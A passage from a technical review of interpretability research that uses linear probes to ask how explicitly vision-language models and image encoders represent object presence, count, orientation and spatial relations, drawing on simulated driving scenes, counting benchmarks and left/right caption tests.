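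Data also appears to matter in real language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as country to capital. For each relation, it tested whether one linear map could take the activation for the subject ("France") to the activation that produces the answer ("Paris"), and whether editing the subject through this map changed the answer as predicted. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text. Nearly perfect maps appeared once the average pair had co-occurred about 1,000 times in one 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 times in another model of similar size and 4,000 times in a 1-billion-parameter model, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. This evidence is correlational, covers only three models,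 and concerns maps between vectors, which are a looser kind of linearity than a single direction. Still, the output layer has the same form for common and rare facts, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

The largest omission from Jiang and colleagues' account is any concept that doesn't come down to a choice between tokens. They assume every concept can be read off the next token, which works for sex in "king" and "queen" but not for whether a paragraph is true. As *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) recounts, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that tracking truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. They support this with experiments in synthetic settings.

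### Predictions

If the incentive argument is right, a contrastive model's single image vectors should explicitly encode whatever distinguishes random images, especially which objects are present. Its image-text scores should be close to chance on distinctions that only twins would expose, where twins are near-identical examples that differ in just that respect. Adding twins to the training data should improve those scores, roughly in proportion to the number of twins while they are rare. A model trained on ordinary captions that reliably matched "left" and "right" to the correct images would be strong evidence against the argument. A linear probe that could distinguish left from right using the same vectors would be much weaker evidence, because training that stops short of the optimum may leave that information in place.

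The more often captions mention a concept, and the harder it is to predict from the preceding words, the more a captioning model should improve on it. The improvement should appear in the model's answers and patch features, but may not appear in an average of those features.

With next-token prediction, common concepts that determine which token comes next should be represented linearly at the last layer, and rare relations less linearly. The theorems don't predict whether this holds for an agent's intentions, which may shape a whole conversation without determining any particular word.

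Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest another test for any of the objectives. If a network computes both presence and a relation, the relation should account for less of the variance than presence does, so a linear probe should detect the relation more often than a comparison of whole vectors does.

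## How explicit are presence and count, compared with relation and orientation?

Comparing concepts fairly requires images that differ in only one concept, and photographs almost never come in such sets. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses images from CARLA, a driving simulator that can render the same street in the same weather with and without a pedestrian.

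For each of four concepts they made two sets of images. In the presence sets, a pedestrian or a traffic barrel either stands ahead or doesn't. The count sets show zero to four of them. The relation sets vary which of a truck's two blinkers is lit, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking along. The orientation sets vary whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is heading left or right. The object is 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres away, with 500 images per answer at each distance. (The roadside pedestrian starts at 10 metres, because at 5 the figure falls outside the camera's view.)

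The six vision-language models have under 4 billion parameters, since the computers in cars can't run larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models. The two versions of VST had extra training in spatial reasoning, and DriveFusionQA had extra training in driving. In each model, a projector converts the vision encoder's patch features into the language model's input format, and the language model produces the answer.

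Theodoridis and colleagues fitted separate linear probes for each layer and distance, and tested them on a simulated town excluded from the training data. They combined the patch features into a single vector in two ways. Average pooling over the whole image tests for explicit encoding. Region pooling averages the left and right parts separately and concatenates the results, much like in the dog-and-sofa example, so a concept is implicit if a probe can read it only from the region-pooled vector. Inside the language model, the probes also received the activation of the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

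These are the accuracy ranges across the six models at the shortest distance, in percent. The encoder probes read the average of the last encoder layer, and the last-token probes read the last layer of the language model.

| Question | Guessing | Encoder probe | Last-token probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 50 | 93–100 | 95–100 | 87–100 |
| Is there a barrel? | 50 | 94–99 | 100 | 82–100 |
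| How many pedestrians? | 20 | 61–74 | 82–89 | 76–87 |
| How many barrels? | 20 | 74–95 | 96–98 | 74–91 |
| Which blinker is on? | 50 | 53–58 | 89–100 | 50–100 |
| Which side of the road? | 50 | 63–74 | 98–100 | 63–100 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50 | 56–71 | 61–67 | 45–53 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50 | 70–86 | 75–87 | 38–50 |

### Presence and count

In the first encoder layers, probes for presence do no better than guessing. By the middle to late layers, they are close to perfect for objects up to 20 metres away. They get worse from 30 metres on, where a pedestrian fills only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image and a barrel 34 by 43. Accuracy partly recovers in the language model. For pedestrians at 50 metres, Ovis2.5's chance-corrected accuracy (0 for guessing, 100 for perfect) rose by 32 percent between the first and last language layers.

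Count is explicit in the encoder but decoded less accurately, and most of the improvement happens in the middle layers of the language model. For pedestrians at 10 metres in Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy rose from 67.6 at language layer 12 to about 87.8 at layer 16, then levelled off.

The dog-and-sofa example shows why count has an advantage over relations. If every dog patch contributes (1, 0), the first coordinate of the average is the share of the image that dogs cover. At a fixed distance, that share grows in proportion to the number of dogs, so averaging preserves count along the same direction as presence. Because Theodoridis and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each distance, their encoder probes could have measured covered area instead of number. The better results for barrels would fit this explanation, since the barrels stand in a neat row while pedestrians can hide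 one another. However, overlap also makes counting harder.

### Relation and orientation

The blinkers were the clearest case of implicit encoding. Probes on average-pooled features stayed near zero chance-corrected accuracy throughout the encoder, while region-pooled probes at 5 metres reached about 85 in Ovis2.5, 73 in Qwen3-VL, and less in the other models. Within one or two middle layers of the language model, accuracy on the average-pooled features jumped from roughly 10 to 90 in nearly every model. At 20 metres and beyond, the encoder kept too little information about the blinkers for the language model to recover.

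No component of these models computes the encoder average. The language model receives the visual features position by position, so it can use their arrangement, and the jump suggests that it does. But the jump appears in a vector that includes the last token, which the model processes with the question in its context. The model may therefore have made the side explicit because the prompt asked about it, and the experiment doesn't show whether the side would be explicit if the prompt had asked an unrelated question.

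The side of the road a pedestrian is on is easier to decode. Probes could already partly recover it from the encoder average, with a chance-corrected accuracy of up to 76 in Ovis2.5, and region-pooled probes were nearly perfect at short range. This may be because a pedestrian is much larger than a blinker and probably much more common in the training data.

A pedestrian's walking direction was the only concept for which probe accuracy stayed close to chance throughout. With 100 test images, an accuracy of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the last-token probes found at most a trace of it. Yet at 5 metres, region-pooled probes could partly read the direction in the middle encoder layers of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. Some spatial information about direction was therefore available to the language model, as it was for the blinkers, but the model didn't convert it into a form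 that the last-token probes could read reliably.

These models appear to encode orientation explicitly in some cases. Probes read a bicycle's direction from the averaged encoder features with 70 to 86 percent accuracy at 5 metres, but accuracy fell to chance from 20 metres on. Theodoridis and colleagues attribute the difference to the bicycle's size.

Differences in size complicate every comparison between these concepts, because a lit bulb changes far fewer pixels than a whole person. The fairest comparison uses only pedestrians at close range. Probes on the encoder average identified whether a pedestrian was present with 93 to 100 percent accuracy, which side of the road they were on with 63 to 74 percent, and which way they were walking with 56 to 71 percent. Since all three tests involve the same kind of object, its size can't explain the whole gap, although reversing a pedestrian's direction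 still changes the image less than removing the pedestrian.

### Whether the directions generalise and affect the output

Theodoridis and colleagues compared probe directions in the last layer to check that the probes had found the concepts and not quirks of each image set. The two directions for the same concept were usually more similar to each other than to the directions for other concepts, but for orientation their cosine similarity never exceeded 0.20. In InternVL3.5, the two presence directions were also much less similar than in the other models, even though both probes worked well.

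They also tested the probes, which had been fitted on simulated images, on real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset, with pedestrians about 5 metres away. The probes detected a pedestrian in 82 to 98 percent of 168 photographs and gave the right count in 62 to 90 percent of 52 photographs. They could not find equivalent photographs for the relations, so the evidence for the contrast between presence and relation comes only from simulated images. They skipped orientation because those probes had already failed on simulated images.

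To steer each model, they asked it to describe an image and added a probe's direction to its activations. One description no longer mentioned a person, and another changed a single barrel to a pair of cones, while the rest of the scene stayed much the same. Steering succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of valid cases for presence and 77 to 100 percent for the two relations. For count, excluding DriveFusionQA, it succeeded in 74 to 98 percent of cases with pedestrians and 43 to 71 percent with barrels. They report no steering results for orientation, which they call the exception.

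The test behind these rates was lenient. A case counted as a success if any of several steering strengths produced the intended change, and there was no comparison with random directions, so the failures may be more informative than the successes. In DriveFusionQA, probes read the number of pedestrians well, but steering changed the described number in only 3 of 38 cases. Fine-tuning may have left the information readable while weakening its effect on the output, although the experiment covered few steering settings.

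### Perceptual and cognitive failure

When asked which blinker was on, InternVL3.5 was right half the time, but a probe on the activation from which it produced that answer was right 99.9 percent of the time. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a *cognitive failure*, meaning that the model answers incorrectly even though a linear probe can recover the correct answer from the last layer. They call it a *perceptual failure* when the model answers incorrectly and the last layer does not linearly encode the correct answer.

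The difference between the model's logits for "left" and "right" is a linear function of its last activation, as it is for "king" and "queen". The model's readout is therefore a linear probe with fixed weights. In a cognitive failure, a linear probe with different weights would have given the correct answer from the same activation.

The cause of the readout failure is less clear. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50 percent on a balanced test, so a constant bias towards one word is a plausible cause. Near-synonyms may also take probability away from the correct token. Theodoridis and colleagues fitted a sparse classifier to the models' scores for all tokens. In several cases it closed most of the gap by using variants of the answer, such as "none" for "no". For InternVL3.5's blinkers it helped only slightly, and the tokens it used were unrelated to left or right. This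 is only weak evidence against both explanations, because the classifier had just 24 examples per answer, including some at distances where the blinker information is gone.

The two versions of VST suggest that training can repair a cognitive failure without changing the encoding much. The model answered 58 percent of the blinker questions correctly after supervised fine-tuning and 81 percent after further reinforcement learning, while last-token probe scores rose only from 98.1 to 99.7 percent. On bicycles, however, the version with reinforcement learning answered only 38 percent of the questions correctly, although a probe reached 87 percent.

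"Perceptual failure" covers two different problems, which probing only the last layer would not distinguish. At 20 metres, the encoder has lost the information about the blinkers, so the obvious remedy is a better encoder. For a pedestrian's direction at 5 metres, the encoder retains some usable structure, and Theodoridis and colleagues identify the language model as the main bottleneck.

### Is "three" one direction or several?

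A count probe that works on pedestrians may not work on other kinds of images. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests whether 46 vision encoders represent the change from two to three in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. It also tests nine other changes, such as clean to dirty in carpets and kitchens, or dog to horse in photographs and sketches.

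Within each kind of image, they matched images of two objects with the images of three objects whose embeddings were closest, then subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. The average difference is the concept's direction. Its score is the average cosine between that direction and differences left out of the average. They also compared the direction with differences from another kind of image to test whether it carries over. They used pairs of random images as the baseline.

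The score beat the baseline in 99.1 percent of tests within one kind of image, but in only 52.2 percent of tests across kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern *fragmented linearity*, meaning that the encoder has a direction for the concept in each kind of image, but not one shared direction. Some concepts are far more fragmented than others.

| Change | Direction detectable across kinds (% of tests) |
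|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3 |
| Young to old | 94.6 |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8 |
| Two to three | 46.9 |
| Dry to wet | 18.3 |

A horse keeps its shape in a sketch, and wrinkles are a sign of age on both faces and hands, but three fingers and a handwritten 3 share almost no visual features.

The results also depend on the type of training. The next table shows them for "two to three" in one encoder of each type. The supervised encoder learned from class labels, DINOv3 from images alone, and MAE from filling in hidden parts of images. CLIP and SigLIP learned contrastively from captions.

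| Encoder | Score within a kind | Detectable across kinds | Score, dots to spheres | Implied cosine, dots to spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.45–0.59 | 4 of 12 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47–0.61 | 6 of 12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| MAE | 0.52–0.67 | 2 of 12 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 12 of 12 | 0.54 | 0.7 |

The last column estimates the cosine between the two directions, because the raw scores understate how well they agree. Two images of spheres differ in more than the number of spheres, so even the spheres' own direction scores only 0.77 in SigLIP. If the direction for dots has a cosine of *c* with the direction for spheres, it should score about *c* times 0.77. It scores 0.54, so *c* is about 0.7. By the same calculation, the supervised encoder's two directions are almost at right angles. Its score of 0.05 still beat the baseline,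 so a shared direction can be detectable but far too weak to be useful.

Encoders differ much less in their scores within a kind of image than in their scores across kinds. A researcher who fitted and tested probes only on dots would find number linearly encoded in all five encoders and miss the main difference between them. Sonthalia and colleagues found that a direction taken from one kind of image worked better for classifying another kind in encoders with higher scores across kinds, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.77 for "two to three".

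Captions are a plausible explanation for the shared directions in CLIP and SigLIP. Images of three dogs and of three cups may both have the word "three" in their captions, so matching images to captions would pull different kinds of three towards a common direction, which class labels don't do. But MAE, which is trained without captions, did about as well as CLIP between dots and spheres, though it failed on every other pair. Dots and spheres are the two kinds of image in which a third object just adds more of the same stuff, so a direction for amount rather than number would be enough there. A handwritten 3 doesn't show three of anything, and it is debatable whether an encoder trained without captions should be expected to connect it with three fingers.

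### Counting beyond four

Small numbers may be a special case, since people recognise up to about four objects at a glance and estimate or count beyond that. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 10,800 synthetic images of 1 to 100 objects, with the models choosing from a list of possible answers. Overall accuracy ranged from 16 to 84 percent. The four stronger models averaged 95 percent for one to four objects, 86 percent for 5 to 20 and 52 percent for 20 to 100. All seven models underestimated when there were more than 50 objects.

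Fu and colleagues also fitted linear probes throughout the models. Probes could read number from averaged patch features early in the vision encoder, and by its end they worked well for both strong and weak models. The models differed in the later language layers, where the weak ones lost the information before the output. For example, InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B use the same type of vision encoder with language models of different sizes, and they scored 16 and 77 percent respectively. Fu and colleagues describe the probing evidence as correlational, but like the traffic-scene results, it suggests that many counting errors arise after the encoder.

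The evidence for *number* in the early encoder is weaker. The probes were fitted on images of solid dots of a fixed size, so a probe could succeed by measuring the total coloured area, which was proportional to the number of dots. The benchmark also includes images with a constant total area, but the probes weren't fitted on those. In these images each object shrinks as the number rises, so the number can be inferred from the size of a single object. The weaker models scored 12 points higher on these images than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that they were using size.

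Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, handled this problem better. They combined three sets of images with 1 to 30 dots, controlling dot size in one, total area in another and the spread of the dots in the third, so that a single shortcut was less likely to work across all of them. They tested pooled or summary features from eleven architectures, first with random weights and then after training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Linear probes identified the exact number in 3 to 17 percent of cases before training and 28 to 35 percent after, where chance is about 3 to 6 percent. Probes on the trained networks also picked which of two images had more dots with at least 95 percent accuracy. The trained networks' features therefore encode rough quantity explicitly but exact number only poorly, without any training in counting.

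Cho and colleagues also measured whether number gets mixed up with the proportion of dots that are white. Probes on AlexNet, an older image classifier, had to choose the image with the higher proportion of white dots when the other image had more white dots. Their accuracy was 49.9 percent with random weights, no better than guessing, and 60.6 percent after training. Cho and colleagues then edited the activations of trained networks to change the angle between the directions for number and for proportion. This hardly changed probe accuracy, but the closer the two sets of directions were to right angles, the less deleting one set hurt the probe for the other quantity. Count probes can therefore be equally accurate on two networks that differ in how separate number is from other quantities.

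For crowds of thousands, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested only whether embeddings can be used to rank images by crowd size. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, they fitted one linear direction per dataset to the embeddings of seven encoders and checked how well it sorted new photographs.

| Dataset | People per photograph | Rank correlation, trained | Rank correlation, random weights |
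|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-QNRF | 49–12,865 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| ShanghaiTech-A | 33–3,139 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| ShanghaiTech-B | 9–578 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

Nonlinear probes predicted crowd size only slightly better than linear ones, so most of the usable information about it is explicit. The same embeddings sort photographs of heads poorly by yaw and roll. The crowd-size direction partly transfers between datasets. The direction fitted to UCF-QNRF sorted ShanghaiTech-A with a correlation of 0.82, but the direction fitted to ShanghaiTech-B, which has smaller crowds, reached only 0.39. It is unclear how much these directions track number itself, because a direction fitted to ratings of photographs' beauty also sorted ShanghaiTech-B by crowd size, with a correlation of 0.49. They may partly track density or texture.

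CLIP's own text embeddings recovered less of this information than linear probes did. When Sonthalia and colleagues replaced each probe's fitted direction with the embedding of the best of 500 text prompts, the correlations on the same models fell from 0.76–0.88 to 0.49–0.59.

### What the comparisons reveal about training objectives

The traffic scenes allow a clean comparison between concepts but not between training objectives. All six models produce text by next-token prediction, and the average of their patch features is not the vector that a contrastive loss would have trained. Their encoders may also have changed since their original training. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) compared vision encoders before and after training as part of a vision-language model. It used grayscale photographs and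 probed for the object's identity and typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, which are built on CLIP, identity and colour both became harder to read from the encoder after this training, especially identity. Both became readable again later in the model, either at the interface between the encoder and the language model or inside the language model. PaliGemma's encoder hardly changed. A concept may therefore be missing from the averaged features of a finished vision-language model for reasons other than its encoder's original objective.

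Stand-alone encoders trained with different objectives also differed very little. An object's typical colour could be read from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, MAE and Swin-V2 with 40 to 44 percent accuracy, compared with 14 percent for always choosing the most common colour. For this property, at least, training with captions gave no visible advantage.

Cho and colleagues came closest to isolating the training objective's effect on how explicitly networks represent count, because they trained one architecture, AlexNet, in several ways on the same number of images.

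| Training of AlexNet | Exact number, 1–30 (%) | Which has more? (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 21.4 | 93.2 |
| Class labels | 29.2 | 95.8 |
| Predicting an image's rotation | 25.1 | 93.3 |
| Contrastive, images only (SimCLR) | 21.4 | 96.7 |
| Contrastive, on random noise | 5.9 | 65.8 |
| Shuffled class labels | 4.9 | 68.9 |

Contrastive training on photographs made exact number no easier to read from the network than it was with random weights, though it helped with comparisons of number. Training on noise or on meaningless labels (the last two rows) destroyed most of the number information that could be read from a random network, so the training data and labels mattered more than the choice among sensible objectives.

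These AlexNet figures do not measure explicit encoding as defined above, because the probes read the features of every location joined together (43,264 numbers) and so could use the arrangement of the dots. That may be why an untrained AlexNet did so well, when most of the untrained networks with pooled features were close to guessing. The pooled networks provide one comparison between objectives, for the Swin-T architecture. Accuracy for exact number was almost the same in a version trained with class labels (30.1 percent) and one trained contrastively with text (30.2 percent). For the proportion of white dots, accuracy was 75.9 percent with class labels and 54.6 percent with text. This comparison is only suggestive, because there was a single network of each type and their training images probably differed.

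The largest difference between objectives is the shared direction for "three" in CLIP and SigLIP, but those encoders learned from far more images than the supervised ones, and probably more varied ones. Sonthalia and colleagues also found, for all ten concepts, that encoders with stronger directions within each kind of image tended to have directions that agreed more between kinds, so captions may matter less than the encoder's overall quality. Training one architecture on the same photographs, once with captions and once with labels, would test whether the captions make the difference.

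## What happens to spatial relations under contrastive training?

Researchers documented the failure of contrastive models on simple spatial relations several years before anyone traced where in the network it arises. For the What's Up benchmark, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023, *What's "up" with vision-language models?*) photographed household objects in 205 sets of four, changing only the objects' placement within each set. One set shows a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. A model receives one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition, and its answer is the caption it scores highest. They also built two benchmarks from existing photographs, with two opposite captions per image.

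| Accuracy (%) | What's Up | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 26.1 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned to answer questions | 47.8 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| XVLM, fine-tuned on COCO | 42.1 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

XVLM, the best of the 18 models on average, had also learned from boxes drawn around individual objects.

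Kamath and colleagues then tested whether each preposition has a consistent direction in CLIP's image vectors. They took the vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under the table, added the one for a bowl under the table, and checked whether the result was closest, among four candidates, to the vector for a bowl on the table. This worked in 9 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent in the same test with colours. The 9 percent is worse than chance, presumably because the bowl under the table is itself a candidate and the added difference was too small or too inconsistent to move the result away from it.

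Contrastively trained models like CLIP handle spatial relations poorly partly because their training captions rarely describe them. In LAION-2B, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web used to train several open versions of CLIP, only about 0.2 percent of captions contain a common spatial preposition used spatially. People rarely mention that a house is above the water, and when they write "left" they may mean the viewer's left or the subject's. The word "background" is four times as common as all those prepositions together. Two CLIP models trained on LAION could tell which of two objects was behind the other 52 percent of the time when the test captions used "behind", and 67 percent of the time when they used "in the background".

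Contrastive training may fail to teach spatial relations partly because a batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in their preposition. Kamath and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on 4 million LAION captions with prepositions, each paired with a copy in which the preposition was reversed. The training loss stayed around 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the reversed copies, and accuracy on the What's Up benchmark fell slightly. They concluded that CLIP could narrow the batch down to the two paired captions but not choose between them. However, guessing between two captions would give a loss of only 0.69 nats, so a loss of 5.0 suggests that something else in the training went wrong too, and the experiment is weak evidence that adding reversed captions can't help.

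The same year, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that vision-language models behave like bags of words, which gave the broader failure its name. Their benchmark, ARO, pairs an image with its caption and a version of that caption with the words rearranged. CLIP chose the right relation caption 59 percent of the time when each type of relation counted equally. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) reports 51.8 percent when every example counts equally.

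### What a mirror leaves unchanged

If a model's image-text score identifies a spatial relation no better than chance, the encoder may never have represented the relation, or it may represent it in a way that doesn't affect the score. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) distinguished these possibilities for *polarity*, meaning which of two objects is on the left. They call it an *access failure* if the pooled image vector encodes polarity but the image-text score doesn't reflect it, and a *pooling failure* if the patch features encode polarity but the pooled vector doesn't.

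Their main tool is a mirror. Let *z*(*I*) be the pooled vector of an image and *z*(*FI*) the vector of its mirror image. Any pooled vector splits into two parts:

$$z^{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I)+z(FI)\big), \qquad z^{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big).$$

The first part is the same for the image and its mirror, while the second, the *flip-odd* part, changes sign. For any linear probe with weights *w*,

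$$w\cdot z(I) - w\cdot z(FI) = 2\,w\cdot z^{-}(I),$$

because the contributions of *z*⁺ cancel. A linear probe can therefore tell an image from its mirror only through *z*⁻. The same holds for a caption, whose vector *t* acts as the weights: the image outscores its mirror exactly when *z*⁻·*t* is above zero.

In the dog-and-sofa example, the two arrangements have the same average patch vector, so *z*⁻ is zero and no caption could separate them. If each patch vector also encoded its position, *z*⁻ would not be zero, and a caption could separate the arrangements if its vector pointed along *z*⁻.

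### Clean photographs: readable but out of reach

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested ten contrastively trained encoders, including several versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2, on 206 left/right photographs from What's Up. A linear probe on *z*⁻ predicted the polarity with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99 for object pairs absent from its training data. A probe on the whole pooled vector reached 0.65 to 0.94, and removing the irrelevant half improved accuracy for every encoder. The polarity is therefore explicit in these vectors, in the sense used here.

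The image-text score did not reflect left-right orientation. For each caption, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou checked whether the correct photograph outscored its mirror image. They repeated the test with the opposite caption, because some encoders score one version of a photograph higher whatever the caption says. One encoder, for example, scored the same version higher in 63.1% of cases with the correct caption and 62.1% with the opposite one. After they corrected for this bias, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%, where chance is 50%.

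Changing the wording of the captions made little difference for most encoders. Of 22 ordinary phrasings, the best for each encoder reached only 0.48 to 0.56 accuracy on held-out objects. A search through a million generated captions left nine encoders near chance. For the tenth, a convolutional CLIP, it found a pair of captions with a median accuracy of 0.678, but the wording was unnatural: one caption in the pair begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side".

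The trouble is the direction in which the captions differ. Let Δμ be the difference between the average image vectors for "left" and "right", Σ the scatter of the vectors around each average, and δ the difference between the two caption vectors. If the image vectors follow a normal distribution around each average, so do their scores, and the probability of a correct choice is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}}\right),$$

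where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When δ is at right angles to Δμ, the fraction is zero and the accuracy is 0.5. In all ten encoders, the caption difference was nearly at right angles to the image-side direction for left versus right (cosines of at most 0.08 in size). The best possible δ would give an accuracy of 0.935 with the same image vectors.

For left and right, the formula predicted the observed accuracy to within 0.016 on average, but this is weak evidence for the formula because every accuracy is close to 0.5. The vertical relations are a better test because accuracy varied more across encoders, from 0.505 to 0.728, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.95. Doubling δ does not change the formula's prediction, so the low accuracy on left and right is not explained by the small difference between the "left" and "right" caption vectors by itself, even though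 their cosine similarity is at least 0.97.

### Composites: the axis survives and the side does not

In a second set of images, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two cut-out objects, A and B, onto a plain background and moved them around a fixed centre in quarter turns, without rotating the objects themselves. This put A to the right of B, then below it, to its left and above it. The left and right versions have objects in the same two places and differ only in which object is in which place.

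The axis (horizontal or vertical) could be decoded from the pooled vectors with an accuracy of 0.998 to 1.000. A linear direction for polarity along the horizontal axis (left or right), fitted on some object pairs and tested on others, reached only 0.46 to 0.59. Nonlinear probes did little better, and only one encoder ever passed the 0.60 threshold that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had set. The same probes almost perfectly recovered an artificial XOR label of similar strength planted in the same vectors, so their poor results on polarity were not due to a lack of power. A method described below, which uses the patch features, identified which of the four arrangements an image showed with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.99 (chance is 0.25).

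Probes on the pooled vectors also failed on VSR, a benchmark built on cluttered everyday photographs, scoring 0.48 to 0.53. The polarity could again be recovered from the patch features, however.

Left and right can be decoded from a pooled vector for a mug and a table but not for two pasted objects, perhaps because the What's Up probe detects something simpler than a relation. In the What's Up photographs, the furniture stays put and a smaller object moves, so a probe could succeed by detecting which side of the picture has something extra. The composites lack this cue because both places are always occupied.

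Another possible explanation is the way the question is posed. On What's Up, the first object in the caption is always the smaller one and the second is always furniture, so "the first object is on the left" describes something visible. With two arbitrary objects, nothing in the picture shows which one is A. A vector might explicitly encode "dog on the left" and still fail a test that uses one direction for all pairs to determine whether A is on the left. The method that uses patch features avoids this problem because it receives the objects' names. The failure of the nonlinear readers would count against this explanation only if they received the names too.

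The composites therefore show convincingly that pooling leaves no general direction for "first object on the left", but they are weaker evidence that pooling removes information about which side each particular object is on. One could test this by fitting a separate probe for each object, such as one that predicts whether the dog is on the left regardless of what the other object is.

### Putting the side back

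The repair that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou propose replaces the plain average of the patch features with an average weighted by position. If patch *j* has the feature *p*ⱼ and the horizontal coordinate *x*ⱼ, running from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, they store a second vector for each image,

$$X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} x_j\,p_j,$$

scaled to length 1. They call it a spatial moment. Its dot product with the caption vector for "dog" is positive if the patches that resemble a dog are mostly on the right, and negative if they are mostly on the left. For the query "dog left of sofa", the method adds *X*·(*t*(sofa) − *t*(dog)) to the ordinary score, with a weight that needs no labelled data.

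The toy example shows why this works. The dog's patch (1, 0) is at position −1 and the sofa's patch (0, 1) is at position 1, so *X* before scaling is (−0.5, 0.5). In the mirrored scene, it is (0.5, −0.5). The query vector is (−1, 1), so the two scenes score 1 and −1, although their plain averages are identical.

Real patch features must be converted before they can be compared with captions, because training only compared captions with the pooled vector. Passing each CLIP patch through the encoder's final layers gives inverted scores, with an accuracy of 0.13 on What's Up. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead approximate the layers after pooling with a linear function, chosen so that the average of the converted patches, weighted as in the encoder, still equals the original image vector. This raises the accuracy to 0.77 without any training.

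The repair was tested on an index of 118,287 COCO photographs. For each query, the index included competing photographs that showed the same two kinds of object in reversed positions.

| Left/right queries | Ordinary score | With spatial moment | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image beats a reversed one | 0.51–0.53 | 0.81–0.96 | 0.50 |
| Correct image ranks first of 21 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.37–0.75 | 0.05 |

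Above/below queries improved similarly. The test suits the method because the reversed competitors come from the centres of the objects' bounding boxes, which a position-weighted average closely approximates.

The gains are smaller in everyday use. The method needs the two objects and the relation identified in the query. An automatic parser recovered them from only 37 percent of freely worded left/right queries, and average accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.63. In ordinary caption search, the method made results worse for captions in which the parser found a relation, because the spatial term could outweigh other differences between images. The method also gives each named object only one location, so it can't handle a photograph with several dogs. Comparing the centres of an object detector's boxes was just as accurate, though it is much slower and the detector sometimes fails to find the objects.

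The repair is strong evidence that the patch features encode which objects are where. It doesn't show that the encoder represents "left of", because the coordinates and the rule for comparing them come from outside the network. The relation is implicit in the patch features, much as Theodoridis and colleagues found for a truck's blinkers.

### The relation word disappears from the sentence vector

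The access failure involves two vectors, and the caption's vector is itself flawed. Garg and Shani built CASP-VL, a set of captions made from descriptions of real photographs. Each caption has up to five sentences, such as "A cup is on a table", and is paired with a copy in which one colour or relation is changed. They trained a linear probe on the original captions to predict the colour (out of 12) or relation (out of 16), then tested whether it predicted the new colour or relation for the edited copy. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on word counts. The table shows accuracy minus chance for CLIP's text encoder.

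| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Sentence vector | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| The edited word's own tokens | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Highest possible score | 0.917 | 0.938 |

The sentence vector kept 94 percent of the word-count score for colour but only 19 percent for relations. A nonlinear probe raised the score for relations only to 0.086. SigLIP and a larger CLIP showed the same gap. In LLaVA, a language model with a vision encoder, the last token of the prompt kept little information about colour or relations, so a summary vector can lose relations even without a contrastive objective.

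The near-perfect score at the word's own token is unsurprising, because the token's activation starts out as a code for that word and an encoder would not easily lose the word's identity there. Garg and Shani accept this, and use the result only to show that the information is lost when the encoder summarises the sentence.

Some of the loss is ordinary compression, since encoding five sentences in one vector discards detail. The probe's input also doesn't indicate which of the five relations counts. Single-sentence captions give a fairer comparison, and with them CLIP still kept only 52 percent of the word-count score for relations, compared with 98 percent for colours.

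Encoding the word "on" is also easier than encoding which object is on which. Garg and Shani tested the latter by swapping the two objects ("cat on mat", "mat on cat") while keeping the words the same. A probe distinguished the original sentences from the swapped ones with an accuracy of only 0.574. Even this may overstate how well the relation is encoded, because the original order is usually more plausible and the probe could have relied on that.

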